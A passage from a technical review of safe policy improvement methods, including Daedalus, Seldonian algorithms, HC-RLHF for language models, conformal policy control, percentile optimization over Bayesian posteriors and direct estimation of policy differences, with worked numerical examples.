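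These numbers are far smaller than the 2 million trajectories the exact bound needed in Adobe's advertising simulator, probably mainly because mountain car leaves room for a large improvement, so even a loose bound can exceed the required value. In the advertising problem, the new policy was only about 12% better than the old one.

### Repeating the procedure

An organisation that adopts a new policy will keep recording data and can use them to look for further improvements. This is technically no longer a batch problem, because new data arrive between decisions. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm for this setting Daedalus.

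Daedalus keeps a list of policies that have passed the test, which at first contains only the initial policy. Each round, it runs the listed policy with the highest estimated value. It adds one fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set, then finds and tests one candidate. Whenever it adds a candidate to the list, it empties the test set.

The probability of adding a bad policy is at most δ in each round, but the risk accumulates over many rounds. The 2015 paper incorrectly stated that the probability of adding at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ, capped at 1. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer provides any guarantee.

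The bound adds the risks of the rounds, so it may be too pessimistic. If the rounds were independent, the risk would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k, but they share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether this formula still holds. Even if it does, it gives 64% after 20 rounds at δ = 0.05. An organisation that plans 20 rounds can instead test at δ/20 = 0.0025 in each, which keeps the total risk at 0.05. In the truncated bound, δ appears only inside a logarithm, so making δ 20 times smaller requires only about 80% more trajectories to keep the variance-dependent term the same size.

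Emptying the test set after each success means the next test starts with very little data. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps all past test trajectories. This breaks the independence that the guarantee relies on. The first test set helps decide which policy the organisation uses next, and that policy generates new training data, which shape the next candidate. Daedalus2 then tests this candidate partly on the first test set, so the weighted returns may be biased. With the exact bound, the guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

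Thomas and colleagues argue that this bias is small and that the exact bound is conservative enough to more than offset it. This is plausible for the exact bound but less reassuring for BCa, whose error rate is close to δ even when the data are independent.

In experiments with Daedalus2, fewer than 0.6% of policies wrongly passed the test in mountain car with every bound, although 5% was allowed. None wrongly passed in a small grid puzzle or a digital-marketing problem. This is encouraging, but the test can only make this error when the candidate is bad, and a search that starts from a policy with plenty of room for improvement may rarely propose a bad one. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that the test would reject a bad candidate. Collecting new data clearly improved returns. With 200 trajectories in total and an approximate bound, Daedalus2 reached an average return between 0.7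 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single batch, because its later trajectories came from better policies.

### Testing several candidates at once

If only one candidate is tested, the result depends entirely on a choice made from a small part of the data. An alternative is to test several candidates on the test set and correct for their number. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies the simplest correction to ℓ candidate policies for a robot that must work with unfamiliar teammates, testing each policy at δ/ℓ. The probability that any of the ℓ bounds fails is then at most δ, so the method can safely return the passing policy with the highest estimated return.

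Dividing δ by the number of candidates makes each test stricter than necessary when the candidates are similar, because their estimation errors then tend to occur together. Cho and colleagues study threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Two nearby cutoffs treat almost the same people, so if the estimate for one is too high, the estimate for the other usually is too.

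The CSPI-MT method estimates how strongly the errors are correlated and simulates normally distributed errors with the same correlations. It then finds the smallest multiple of the standard error for which all the lower bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ. For a single candidate at δ = 0.05, this multiple is 1.64. For ten candidates, dividing δ by ten would raise it to 2.58, but about 2.1 is enough if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9.

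CSPI-MT uses 20% of the data to choose which cutoffs to test. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds cutoffs with higher estimated gains only if all the predicted lower bounds stay above zero. It tests the whole set on the other 80%, and if several pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated gain. Its guarantee is asymptotic.

Cho and colleagues also propose a version for a single cutoff, CSPI, which changes how the search predicts the test result. In High Confidence Policy Improvement, the search predicts that a candidate will pass if its predicted bound reaches the required value. But a candidate whose predicted bound only just reaches that value has about a 50% chance of passing, even if the prediction is unbiased, because the actual bound is as likely to fall below the prediction as above it. CSPI multiplies each cutoff's estimated gain by its estimated probability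 of passing, so it can choose a cutoff with a smaller gain if that cutoff is more likely to pass.

At δ = 0.05, both methods found a passing policy more than twice as often as the t-test version of High Confidence Policy Improvement on two synthetic datasets. They did so about 50% more often on data from a French experiment that compared public and private job counselling for 33,797 unemployed people. When no policy was better than the baseline, their error rates stayed below δ.

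CSPI tests only one cutoff, so much of this gain must come from something other than testing several, probably the use of doubly robust estimates. Testing several cutoffs helped most when the score was only weakly related to the treatment's effect and most people did not respond to the treatment. The exact version of the older algorithm found no improvements, but Cho and colleagues ran it with Hoeffding's inequality instead of the much tighter truncated bound, so this comparison is not entirely fair.

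### From policy value to constraints of any kind

The split-and-test design does not depend on what the test measures. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), turned it into a general approach, the Seldonian framework, named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. An algorithm that computes a solution a(D) from data D is Seldonian if

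Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The solution can be a policy, a classifier or a formula for predicting grades. Safe policy improvement is the special case in which g is the required value minus the new policy's value. Algorithms that rely on an approximation, such as a t-test, are called "quasi-Seldonian", which corresponds to "semi-safe" in the earlier paper.

The user can set several constraints, each with its own δ. A hospital whose reward counts survival but not pain could add a constraint on pain. The user only has to recognise undesirable behaviour in a recorded history, for example by scoring it −1 if it contains the behaviour and 0 if not. The algorithm uses importance weights to estimate how a new policy would change the average score. In a simulated insulin-dosing problem, the constraint was on low blood sugar.

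Testing more candidates can raise the probability of returning a bad policy, because a mistake in any one test can let a bad policy through. Adding constraints doesn't have this effect, because a single candidate has to pass every test. A candidate that violates a constraint is returned only if the test for that constraint wrongly passes it. If each test has an error probability of at most δ, the probability of returning a policy that violates any constraint is therefore still at most δ. However, good candidates also fail more often when there are more constraints.

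Thomas and colleagues also applied the framework outside reinforcement learning, using nine entrance exams to predict the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students in their first three semesters of university. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian version kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05, with a probability of about 95%. In a second task, predicting whether a student's average would be above 3.0, they tried five definitions of fairness. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one, while the Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five without a significant loss of accuracy.

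Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot prevent harms the user did not think to specify. The University of Massachusetts' *AI Safety Research* page lists later work by the group on environments that change over time, populations that differ between training and use, and a machine-checked proof of parts of the safety test.

### Training language models with a safety test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to language models. Developers commonly train these models on human judgements of which of two responses is better. A "reward model" learns to predict the judgements, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. The method uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, both trained on human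 comparisons.

HC-RLHF trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin, below a threshold. Like the predicted bound in High Confidence Policy Improvement, the margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the held-out test. It is larger than a t-test would require, to allow for overfitting during training. The trained model then answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns no solution.

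This test needs no importance weights, because a developer can run the new model on the held-out prompts and score its responses. A hospital, by contrast, cannot see what would have happened to past patients under another treatment. Without the weights, the variance is much lower, so a small test set is enough. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 samples for training and only 4,000 for the test, whereas High Confidence Policy Improvement uses most of its data for the test.

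In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the test, so these trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a similar constraint but no margin or final test. At five increasingly strict thresholds, HC-RLHF produced a safe model every time, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest. Each threshold had only one run, so this is weak evidence. The extra caution does not seem to have made the model less helpful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF model more helpful in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

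The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model. If the cost model scores a kind of harm incorrectly, the test will have the same error, and a low average can still include some very harmful responses. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the held-out ones, which Chittepu and colleagues note may not hold when people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

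### Optimizing the lower bound directly

*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies buses that follow a fixed route but can leave it to pick up passengers who have requested a ride. The aim is to find the policy with the highest lower bound. The truncated bound is slow to compute for each new policy, and trajectories with weights above the truncation threshold don't show how to change the policy to raise the bound.

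Their solution is to train a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters. To get training data, they randomly change the recorded policy's parameters to create many similar policies, and compute a 90% lower bound for each from the same recorded trajectories. They then adjust the policy's parameters step by step to raise the predicted bound, and stop when the policy has moved too far from the recorded one.

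In a simulation with five fixed and four optional stops, the method raised average ridership in the worst 5% of outcomes by 11.30%, from 57.07 to 63.52 passengers per hour. Daedalus raised it by 0.77%, and the best of three standard offline learning methods raised it by 8.55%. Kang and colleagues also tested the method on a simulation of a real Chicago bus route, where performance rose steadily during training.

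The method as described does not provide the certified guarantee they claim for the resulting policies, because it uses the same trajectories to search among many policies and to compute their bounds, with no final test on held-out data. The 90% confidence applies to a policy fixed in advance, not to one chosen because its bound looked high, and the network's prediction errors are a further source of overestimation. Staying close to the recorded policy probably limits the damage, and the simulated gains may well be real. But part of the advantage over Daedalus may come from skipping the test that makes Daedalus slow. Setting aside some trajectories for a final test would restore the guarantee, but the method would then sometimes return no new policy.

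### Limiting a new policy instead of rejecting it

All the tests so far end in acceptance or rejection. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead take a policy that someone has already trained and limit how far it can depart from a policy known to be safe. The limited policy is

π_κ(a | s) ∝ min( π_new(a | s), κ π_safe(a | s) )

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the new policy takes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. With κ = 2, the limited policy uses 0.2 and 0.8, close to the new policy. With κ = 0.5, it uses 0.5 and 0.5, and with κ = 0.125 it is identical to the safe policy.

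To choose κ, the method starts with the safest value and increases it step by step. At each value, it uses recorded data and importance weights to estimate the average loss under the limited policy. The loss might be 1 for a false medical claim and 0 otherwise. The method adds an allowance for one future case with the largest possible loss, and stops before the total exceeds the user's tolerance. The organisation can then apply the limit without retraining, by drawing actions from one of the two policies and rejecting some of them.

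High Confidence Policy Improvement also mixes an old policy with a new one, but it chooses the mixture before the test, which can still reject that mixture. Conformal Policy Control uses the recorded losses to decide how much of the new policy to allow, so it makes a small change when the losses support only a small one.

The guarantee also differs in that it limits the *average* loss, over both possible datasets and future cases, to the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much κ would change if one record were replaced. It does not ensure that the policy chosen from a particular dataset is within the tolerance with probability 1 − δ.

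Prinster and colleagues point out that neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and δ = 0.05. A method that produces a policy with an expected loss of 0.05 on 90% of datasets and 0.55 on the other 10% has an average loss of 0.10. It meets the average guarantee but fails the high-probability one, because its loss exceeds the tolerance on 10% of datasets and δ allows only 5%. A method with a loss of 0.10 on 95% of datasets and 1 on the rest meets the high-probability guarantee but fails the average one, because its average loss is 0.145.

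In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates biological molecule design. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Conformal Policy Control limited this share, and moderate limits slightly improved the sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The exact weights in the theorem require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

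The method also needs a policy whose expected loss is already within the tolerance. It limits only the loss and does not guarantee that the new policy earns more reward than the old one, so an organisation that wants that guarantee would still need to test the policy's value.

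## Percentile optimization over a Bayesian posterior

Percentile optimization uses the whole record to update a prior over models of the environment, then uses the resulting posterior to choose a policy. It needs no held-out test, which would leave less data for finding a better policy, and no importance weights, which become unstable over long sequences of decisions. However, the analyst has to supply a prior, and the best policy is hard to compute.

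### From counts to a distribution of values

In an example from Petrik and Russell, an action leads to one of three next states. The true probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, but the analyst does not know them. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter for each next state, and when all the parameters are 1, every list is equally likely.

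The analyst updates the prior by adding the observed counts to its parameters. If the record has 3, 2 and 5 transitions to the three states, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) becomes Dirichlet(4, 3, 6). The posterior mean of each probability is its parameter divided by the sum of the parameters, which gives 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. The third probability has a standard deviation of 0.13. Ten times as many observations in the same proportions would reduce it to 0.05.

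Doing this for every state and action gives a posterior over whole models. Each draw from it contains a list of next-state probabilities for every state-action pair. These methods usually treat the rewards as known, so each draw gives a complete Markov decision process M, in which one can calculate the value of any policy. Evaluating a policy in 1,000 draws gives 1,000 possible values, and their spread shows how uncertain the policy's value is.

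The calculation uses only which states followed which actions, so it doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities. It also covers actions that never appear in the data, because their posterior is the prior. With a flat prior, the values of these actions vary widely between draws, which usually makes the method less likely to choose them. The method may still recommend one of them if the prior is narrow.

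The prior can matter greatly even for actions in the record. Suppose an action appears there ten times and can lead to any of 500 states, the number of active customer groups in the catalogue study. A flat Dirichlet prior then has a weight of 500/510, or 98%, in the posterior mean. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, consider hierarchical models more practical because these models let data from one state inform the estimates for others.

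### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor proposed the percentile criterion in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*. It asks for a policy π and a number y that solve

maximize y subject to Pr( ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

With 1,000 posterior draws and δ = 0.05, y for a single policy is the 51st lowest of its 1,000 values, since 950 of them are at least that high. The criterion selects the policy with the highest y. Suppose policy A has a mean value of 60 with a posterior standard deviation of 10, and policy B has a mean of 57 with a standard deviation of 3. If both distributions are normal, the 5th percentiles are about 43.6 for A and 52.1 for B, so the criterion selects B.

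In finance, this lower percentile is called the value-at-risk of ρ(π, M) at level δ, so the criterion maximizes value-at-risk. The risk here comes from not knowing the model, since ρ already averages over the random outcomes of individual patients or customers.

Searching among many policies does not inflate the error rate as it does in a frequentist test. The posterior probability is conditional on the data, and once the data are fixed, the chosen policy is fixed too, so its exact percentile means the same as if it had been the only candidate. If the analyst estimates percentiles from a small number of posterior draws, the search will favor policies that happen to do well in those draws. Taking more draws reduces this bias and requires only computing time.

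The criterion doesn't measure how badly a policy does under the worst models. Suppose one policy is worth 50 in 95% of the draws and 0 in the rest, and another is worth 49 in 95% and 45 in the rest. At δ = 0.05 the first scores higher, 50 to 49, though a hospital would probably choose the second.

### Why the problem is hard

In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) solve the problem exactly when the transitions are known and the uncertainty about the rewards is normal. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of the rewards. Each weight x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The sum has a normal distribution, so its percentile is

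Σ x(s, a) μ(s, a) − z × (standard deviation of the sum)

where μ(s, a) is the mean reward and z is 1.64 for δ = 0.05. The weights must satisfy some linear equations, and finding the best ones is a second-order cone program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

The general problem is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Suppose the posterior consists of 1,000 equally likely lists of rewards. For a given target y, each list imposes one linear inequality on the weights, and the policy has to satisfy at least 950 of them. Checking whether any policy satisfies a particular set of 950 is easy, but there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose which 50 to drop. Finding the largest group of linear inequalities that can all hold at once is a well-known NP-hard problem.

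Uncertain transitions make the problem harder still, because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, the discount factor is 0.95, and the probability of surviving each step is either 0.8 or 1, with equal posterior probability. The machine is worth 4.2 in the first case and 20 in the second, for an average of 12.1. In a model with the average survival probability, 0.9, it is worth only 6.9.

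For uncertain transitions, Delage and Mannor use a second-order approximation that corrects the mean model's value using the variances and covariances of the transition probabilities. In the machine example, such a correction raises the value from 6.9 to 9.9. Petrik and Russell say the approach finds good solutions but has no guarantee and does not work with every kind of posterior.

Mixed-integer programs can solve the problem exactly when the number of models is limited. Yes-or-no variables encode the policy's action in each state, and other variables hold the value of each state in each model. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) applies the percentile approach to disaster relief. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle et al., 2021) reports that such programs had until then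 been limited to small problems.

### The worst case over an ambiguity set

The standard workaround replaces the percentile with a lower bound on it. The analyst builds an ambiguity set 𝒫 that contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value in the set:

max over π of min over M in 𝒫 of ρ(π, M)

Whenever the true model is in the set, the policy's value is at least its worst-case value over the set. The set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, so the worst-case value cannot exceed the percentile.

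For arbitrary sets, this problem is NP-hard too. It becomes manageable if the set is *rectangular*, which means that each state-action pair has its own set 𝒫(s, a) of next-state probabilities and 𝒫 contains every combination of their members. The solution then satisfies the robust Bellman recursion:

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

The value function v gives the guaranteed value of starting from each state. One can compute v by starting with v = 0 everywhere and applying the recursion repeatedly. When γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The result is a policy and a lower bound on its value.

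In the standard construction, each 𝒫(s, a) is a credible region around the posterior mean. For each state-action pair, the analyst draws many probability distributions from the posterior and computes each one's distance from the mean, usually as the sum of the absolute differences. The analyst then sets the radius so that the region contains a fraction 1 − δ/(SA) of the draws, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

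### How much the bound gives away

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one decision, one action and three possible next states. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), so the mean probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The rewards for reaching the states are 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the required confidence is 80%.

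One hundred posterior draws give a credible region with a radius of 0.277. The worst list of probabilities in the region shifts half the radius, about 0.14, from a good state to the bad one, which raises the bad state's probability to 0.18. The guaranteed value is therefore 0.25 × 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.025.

The percentile itself is much higher. If q is the probability of the bad state, the value is 0.25 − 1.25q. The posterior for q is Beta(1, 20), so q is at most 0.077 with probability 80%. The percentile is therefore 0.153, though Lobo and colleagues give it as 0.17. The credible region's bound of 0.025 holds with probability 98%, well above the required 80%.

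The region is too wide because it allows for errors that don't affect the value. Most of the uncertainty is about how probability divides between the two good states, which have the same value. It increases the radius, and the worst case is then calculated as if the full radius could go toward raising the probability of the bad state.

Petrik and Russell attribute this to how much the guarantee covers. If the true model is in the set, the lower bound holds simultaneously for every policy and every value function. With 50 states and 5 actions there are 5⁵⁰ deterministic policies, but the organisation will use only one.

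The union bound is more conservative for larger problems because it adds up the failure probabilities of all the regions. With 50 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, each of the 250 regions can fail with probability at most 0.0002, so it has to cover 99.98% of its posterior. Estimating such an extreme percentile takes many thousands of draws. Behzadian and colleagues consider the construction impractical when there are many states and actions.

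Using a rectangular set also means taking the worst case in each state independently. Suppose a policy passes through ten states, and the uncertainty about each adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to the policy's value. The errors partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of √10, and its 5th percentile is 5.2 below the mean. Taking the 5th percentile in each state separately would put the total 16.4 below the mean. The union bound allows each state a failure probability of only 0.005, which would put the total 25.8 below the mean.

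### Changing the shape of the sets

Behzadian and colleagues show that a set's width in one direction matters more than its volume. They measure this width by the span of 𝒫(s, a), which is the difference between the highest and lowest expected value of the next step over all p in the set. The certified value falls short of the best possible percentile by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, this bound is 20 times the largest span.

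Their algorithm computes a value function in the mean model, then changes the distance measure so that errors count more for next states with unusually high or low values. This narrows the region in the directions that most affect the value. The new shape may no longer contain enough of the posterior, so the algorithm then recomputes the radius. For the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, they report that reshaping raises the certified value from −0.06 to 0.16. The 0.16 is slightly above the exact percentile of 0.153, so it must contain some sampling or rounding error. The starting value of −0.06 also differs from the 0.025 of Lobo and colleagues.

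In five test problems with δ = 0.05, reshaping reduced the gap between the certified value and the mean model's prediction by a factor of 2.8 on average. The gap fell from 77% of the predicted value to 12% for balancing a pole on a cart, but only from 97% to 90% for inventory management.

### RSVF

Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), drops the requirement that the set contain the true model with high probability.

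If the value function v is known, the best ambiguity set is the set of all p with p·v ≥ g(v), where p·v is the expected value of the next state and g(v) is the level that p·v reaches or exceeds with the required posterior probability. The worst case over this set is exactly g(v), so the set is no more pessimistic than necessary. In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, it contains every p that gives the bad state a probability of at most 0.077, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between the other two states.

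But v is unknown in advance, because it depends on the ambiguity sets. For some posteriors, keeping only the lists that satisfy p·v ≥ g(v) for every possible v makes the worst case too optimistic, because it removes all the lists for which p·v is as low as g(v).

RSVF relies on a weaker condition. For a given v, a set is safe if it contains at least one list with p·v ≤ g(v), because its worst case is then no higher than g(v). The algorithm builds sets that meet this condition for a growing collection of value functions:

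1. Choose an initial value function and put it in the collection.
2. For each state-action pair and each v in the collection, use posterior draws to find g(v), the level that p·v reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA).
3. For each state-action pair, find the smallest ball that contains, for every v in the collection, at least one list with p·v ≤ g(v). This is a linear program.
4. Solve the robust Bellman recursion with these balls, which gives a policy and a new value function v̂.
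5. If every ball also contains a list with p·v̂ ≤ g(v̂), stop. Otherwise add v̂ to the collection and return to step 2.

With only one value function in the collection, a ball can shrink to a single pessimistic list, which shows how different these sets are from credible regions. When the algorithm stops, each one-step bound on v̂ holds with probability 1 − δ/(SA), so they all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the policy's true value is at least v̂ in every state.

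RSVF may never stop, so Petrik and Russell's implementation switches to credible regions after 100 rounds. They prove that the bound is safe but not that it is tight. RSVF also still uses a union bound over all state-action pairs and assumes the worst case independently in each state. It never violated its guarantee in their tests on full decision problems, which suggests that it too is overly cautious.

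The guarantee is valid only in the Bayesian reading. Given the data, v̂ is fixed, so a bound that holds for each fixed v also holds for v̂. In the frequentist reading, the dataset is random and v̂ varies with it, so the analyst needs a bound that holds for many value functions simultaneously.

### The value-at-risk Bellman operator

Lobo and colleagues do without ambiguity sets altogether. They put the percentile directly into the recursion:

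v(s) = max over a of VaR_α[ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

where VaR_α is the value that the quantity in brackets reaches or exceeds with posterior probability 1 − α. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a large number of models from the posterior, and set v to 0 in every state.
2. For each state and action, compute the quantity in brackets in every drawn model and take its α percentile.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest percentile, and make this percentile the new v(s).
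4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v almost stops changing.

Like the ordinary recursion, this one converges to a unique solution. In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, which has only one decision, that solution is the percentile itself.

With several states, the guarantee requires α = δ/S. A deterministic policy takes one action in each state, so its value depends on S one-step bounds. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/S, so all S hold with probability at least 1 − δ. When they all hold, the policy's true value is at least v in every state. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, α is 0.001, compared with 0.0002 for each region when the union bound covers all 250 state-action pairs.

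If the posterior is approximately normal, the percentile can be computed without sorting draws. It is the mean of the quantity in brackets minus z times its standard deviation, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. The number of states affects z only slightly: with 5,000 states, z would be 4.26. In the limit of large datasets, the gap between the certified value and the best possible percentile shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

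The operator still adds up a separate percentile for each state, so when errors in different states would cancel, it loses as much as a rectangular set does. Lobo and colleagues call this the method's main limitation. They suggest replacing value-at-risk with *conditional* value-at-risk, the average over the worst share α of models. Conditional value-at-risk is easier to optimize when errors in different states are related. It is also never higher than value-at-risk, so it would still give a valid lower bound.

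### Why credible regions grow with the number of states

Lobo and colleagues also compare the size of credible regions with that of the sets their operator implicitly uses. With plenty of data, the posterior for one state-action pair is close to a normal distribution in S − 1 dimensions, because its S probabilities must add up to 1.

After rescaling so that the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, a ball that contains 95% of this distribution has radius √χ², where χ² is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. This radius grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, as the typical length of a random vector does. But the value depends on p only through a single weighted sum, so only uncertainty along one direction affects it. Along that direction, a 95% lower bound is 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, however many states there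 are.

The ratio of the two is 1.5 for 3 states, 5.0 for 50 and 9.3 for 200, so it grows roughly as √S. Lobo and colleagues prove that *any* credible region must be larger by at least about this factor in some direction. The guaranteed value doesn't necessarily suffer this much, because the region may be wide in a direction that hardly affects the value. If an action can lead to only three of the 200 states and the prior rules out the others, the relevant number of states is 3.

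The gains in their experiments vary accordingly. At δ = 0.05, they computed policies from one set of posterior draws and measured the 5th percentile of each policy's value on another:

| Problem | States | Value-at-risk operator | Credible regions | Reshaped credible regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 5 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| Inventory | 30 | 458 | 370 | 454 |
| Pest control | 50 | −4,577 | −6,013 | −5,408 |

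The operator helped most in pest control, the problem with the most states, and hardly at all in river swimming. In the inventory problem, reshaping the credible regions gave almost the same result. A simpler method that gives weight to the average value did slightly better there, at 461, but has no such guarantee. All these figures use draws from the same posterior, so they show how well the methods optimize the percentile but do not test whether the prior is right.

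### A high percentile is not yet an improvement

The percentile criterion applies to the new policy's value alone. If the baseline is known to be worth 50, a certified value of 52 justifies a change. But the baseline's value usually depends on the same unknown model. Suppose the baseline is worth 60 in 90% of the posterior draws and 45 in the other 10%, while a new policy is worth 52 in all of them. At δ = 0.05 the baseline's percentile is 45 and the new policy's is 52, so the new policy ranks higher under the criterion, although it is worse than the baseline with probability 90%. Ruling this out requires a guarantee on the difference between the two policies' values in each model.

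## Comparing with the baseline itself instead of a fixed target

In High Confidence Policy Improvement, Thomas and colleagues let the user choose the value that a new policy must reach. Users who choose the baseline's value usually have only an estimate of it. Suppose the baseline's true value is 0.50, but unlucky outcomes in the recorded data lower the estimate to 0.47. A new policy with a true value of 0.48 can then correctly pass a test against 0.47, leaving the organisation with a worse policy than the baseline. This can easily happen, because an estimate with symmetric errors is too low about half the time.

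A simple repair is to compute a lower bound on the new policy's value and an upper bound on the baseline's, each with failure probability δ/2, and switch only if the lower bound is above the upper one. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and when they do, a policy that passes is better than the baseline. But this wastes data, because the two estimates often err in the same direction, which can make their difference much more precise than either estimate.

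### Estimating the difference from shared data

Suppose a website has two advertisements and showed each with probability 1/2 while it collected data. The baseline and a new policy choose the same ad for 90% of visitors, who click it 10% of the time. For the other 10% of visitors, the new policy's choice has a click rate of 15% and the baseline's has 10%. The new policy therefore raises the overall click rate from 10% to 10.5%.

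With 10,000 visitors, the importance-weighted estimates of the two click rates each have a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. At δ = 0.05, using two separate bounds would require an estimated gain of 1.7 points. But both estimates use the same visitors, and a click by someone for whom the policies agree affects both equally. The errors therefore have a correlation of 0.87, which reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.22 points. Testing the difference directly requires an estimated gain of 0.37 points. For an estimated gain of 0.5 points to pass, the separate bounds need about 120,000 visitors and the direct test needs about 5,400.

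Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate the difference directly as

(1/n) Σ [ (π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)) / β(a | s) ] × r

where π is the new policy, π_b the baseline and β the behaviour policy. Records for which the two policies give the recorded action the same probability contribute nothing. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two estimates' variances minus twice their covariance. If the variances are equal, the difference is easier to estimate than the new policy's value alone whenever the correlation is above 0.5. When the policies have little in common, this advantage disappears.

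Subtracting a constant from every reward can reduce the variance further without biasing the estimate, because the difference in weights is zero on average. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) had already used a more flexible version for an ad placement system. It subtracts a prediction based only on things that neither policy can change, such as the time of day. Seasons strongly affect how often people click, but they affect both policies similarly.

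In one of Jeunen and Ustimenko's simulations, the true difference between the two policies was 0.005. Separate intervals for the policies overlapped in every setting, so comparing them never revealed the difference, but estimating it directly could. Jeunen and Ustimenko also tried the method on a short-video platform with more than 160 million monthly users. A policy trained to maximize a lower bound on its own value raised the target metric by 0.04% to 0.27% (a 95% interval), and one trained to maximize a lower bound on the difference raised it by 0.14% to 0.32%. These intervals overlap and come from separate tests, so this is only weak evidence that the second policy is better.

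If the baseline also generated the data, its estimated value is the average recorded reward. The estimated improvement of the new policy over the baseline is then the average of (w − 1)r across records, where w is the importance weight and r is the reward. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) uses this for what it calls gated deployment. The baseline keeps running while a lower bound on the improvement is updated after every record, and the new policy takes over once that bound is above zero. An ordinary confidence bound would not allow such repeated checks, because each one adds another chance of error.

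Their bound comes from an imaginary series of bets. For each possible difference v, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that v is wrong. Leaving out a second bet that makes use of the weights' known average of 1, each record multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(wr − r − v)

where λ depends only on earlier records. If v is the true difference, this factor is 1 on average, so the bets are fair. The probability that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The method rejects every v for which it does, and the values that remain form an interval that is valid at all times. This is an exact guarantee for single decisions with bounded weights and rewards.

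In an experiment with two handwritten-digit classifiers whose accuracies differed by about 0.17, the method identified the better one after 657 records at δ = 0.01. An A/B test, which chooses between the two policies at random for each decision, needed 440 records, but the new policy made 220 of those decisions before anyone knew whether it was better.

The same change works in a held-out safety test. *Policy Learning with Abstention* computes its lower bound on the difference between the candidate and the baseline. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) does the same for language models that generate N answers and return the one with the highest predicted reward. The baseline is N = 1, and a larger N replaces it only if the lower bound on its improvement is positive. The bounds hold for all tested values of N at once, but only in the limit of large samples.

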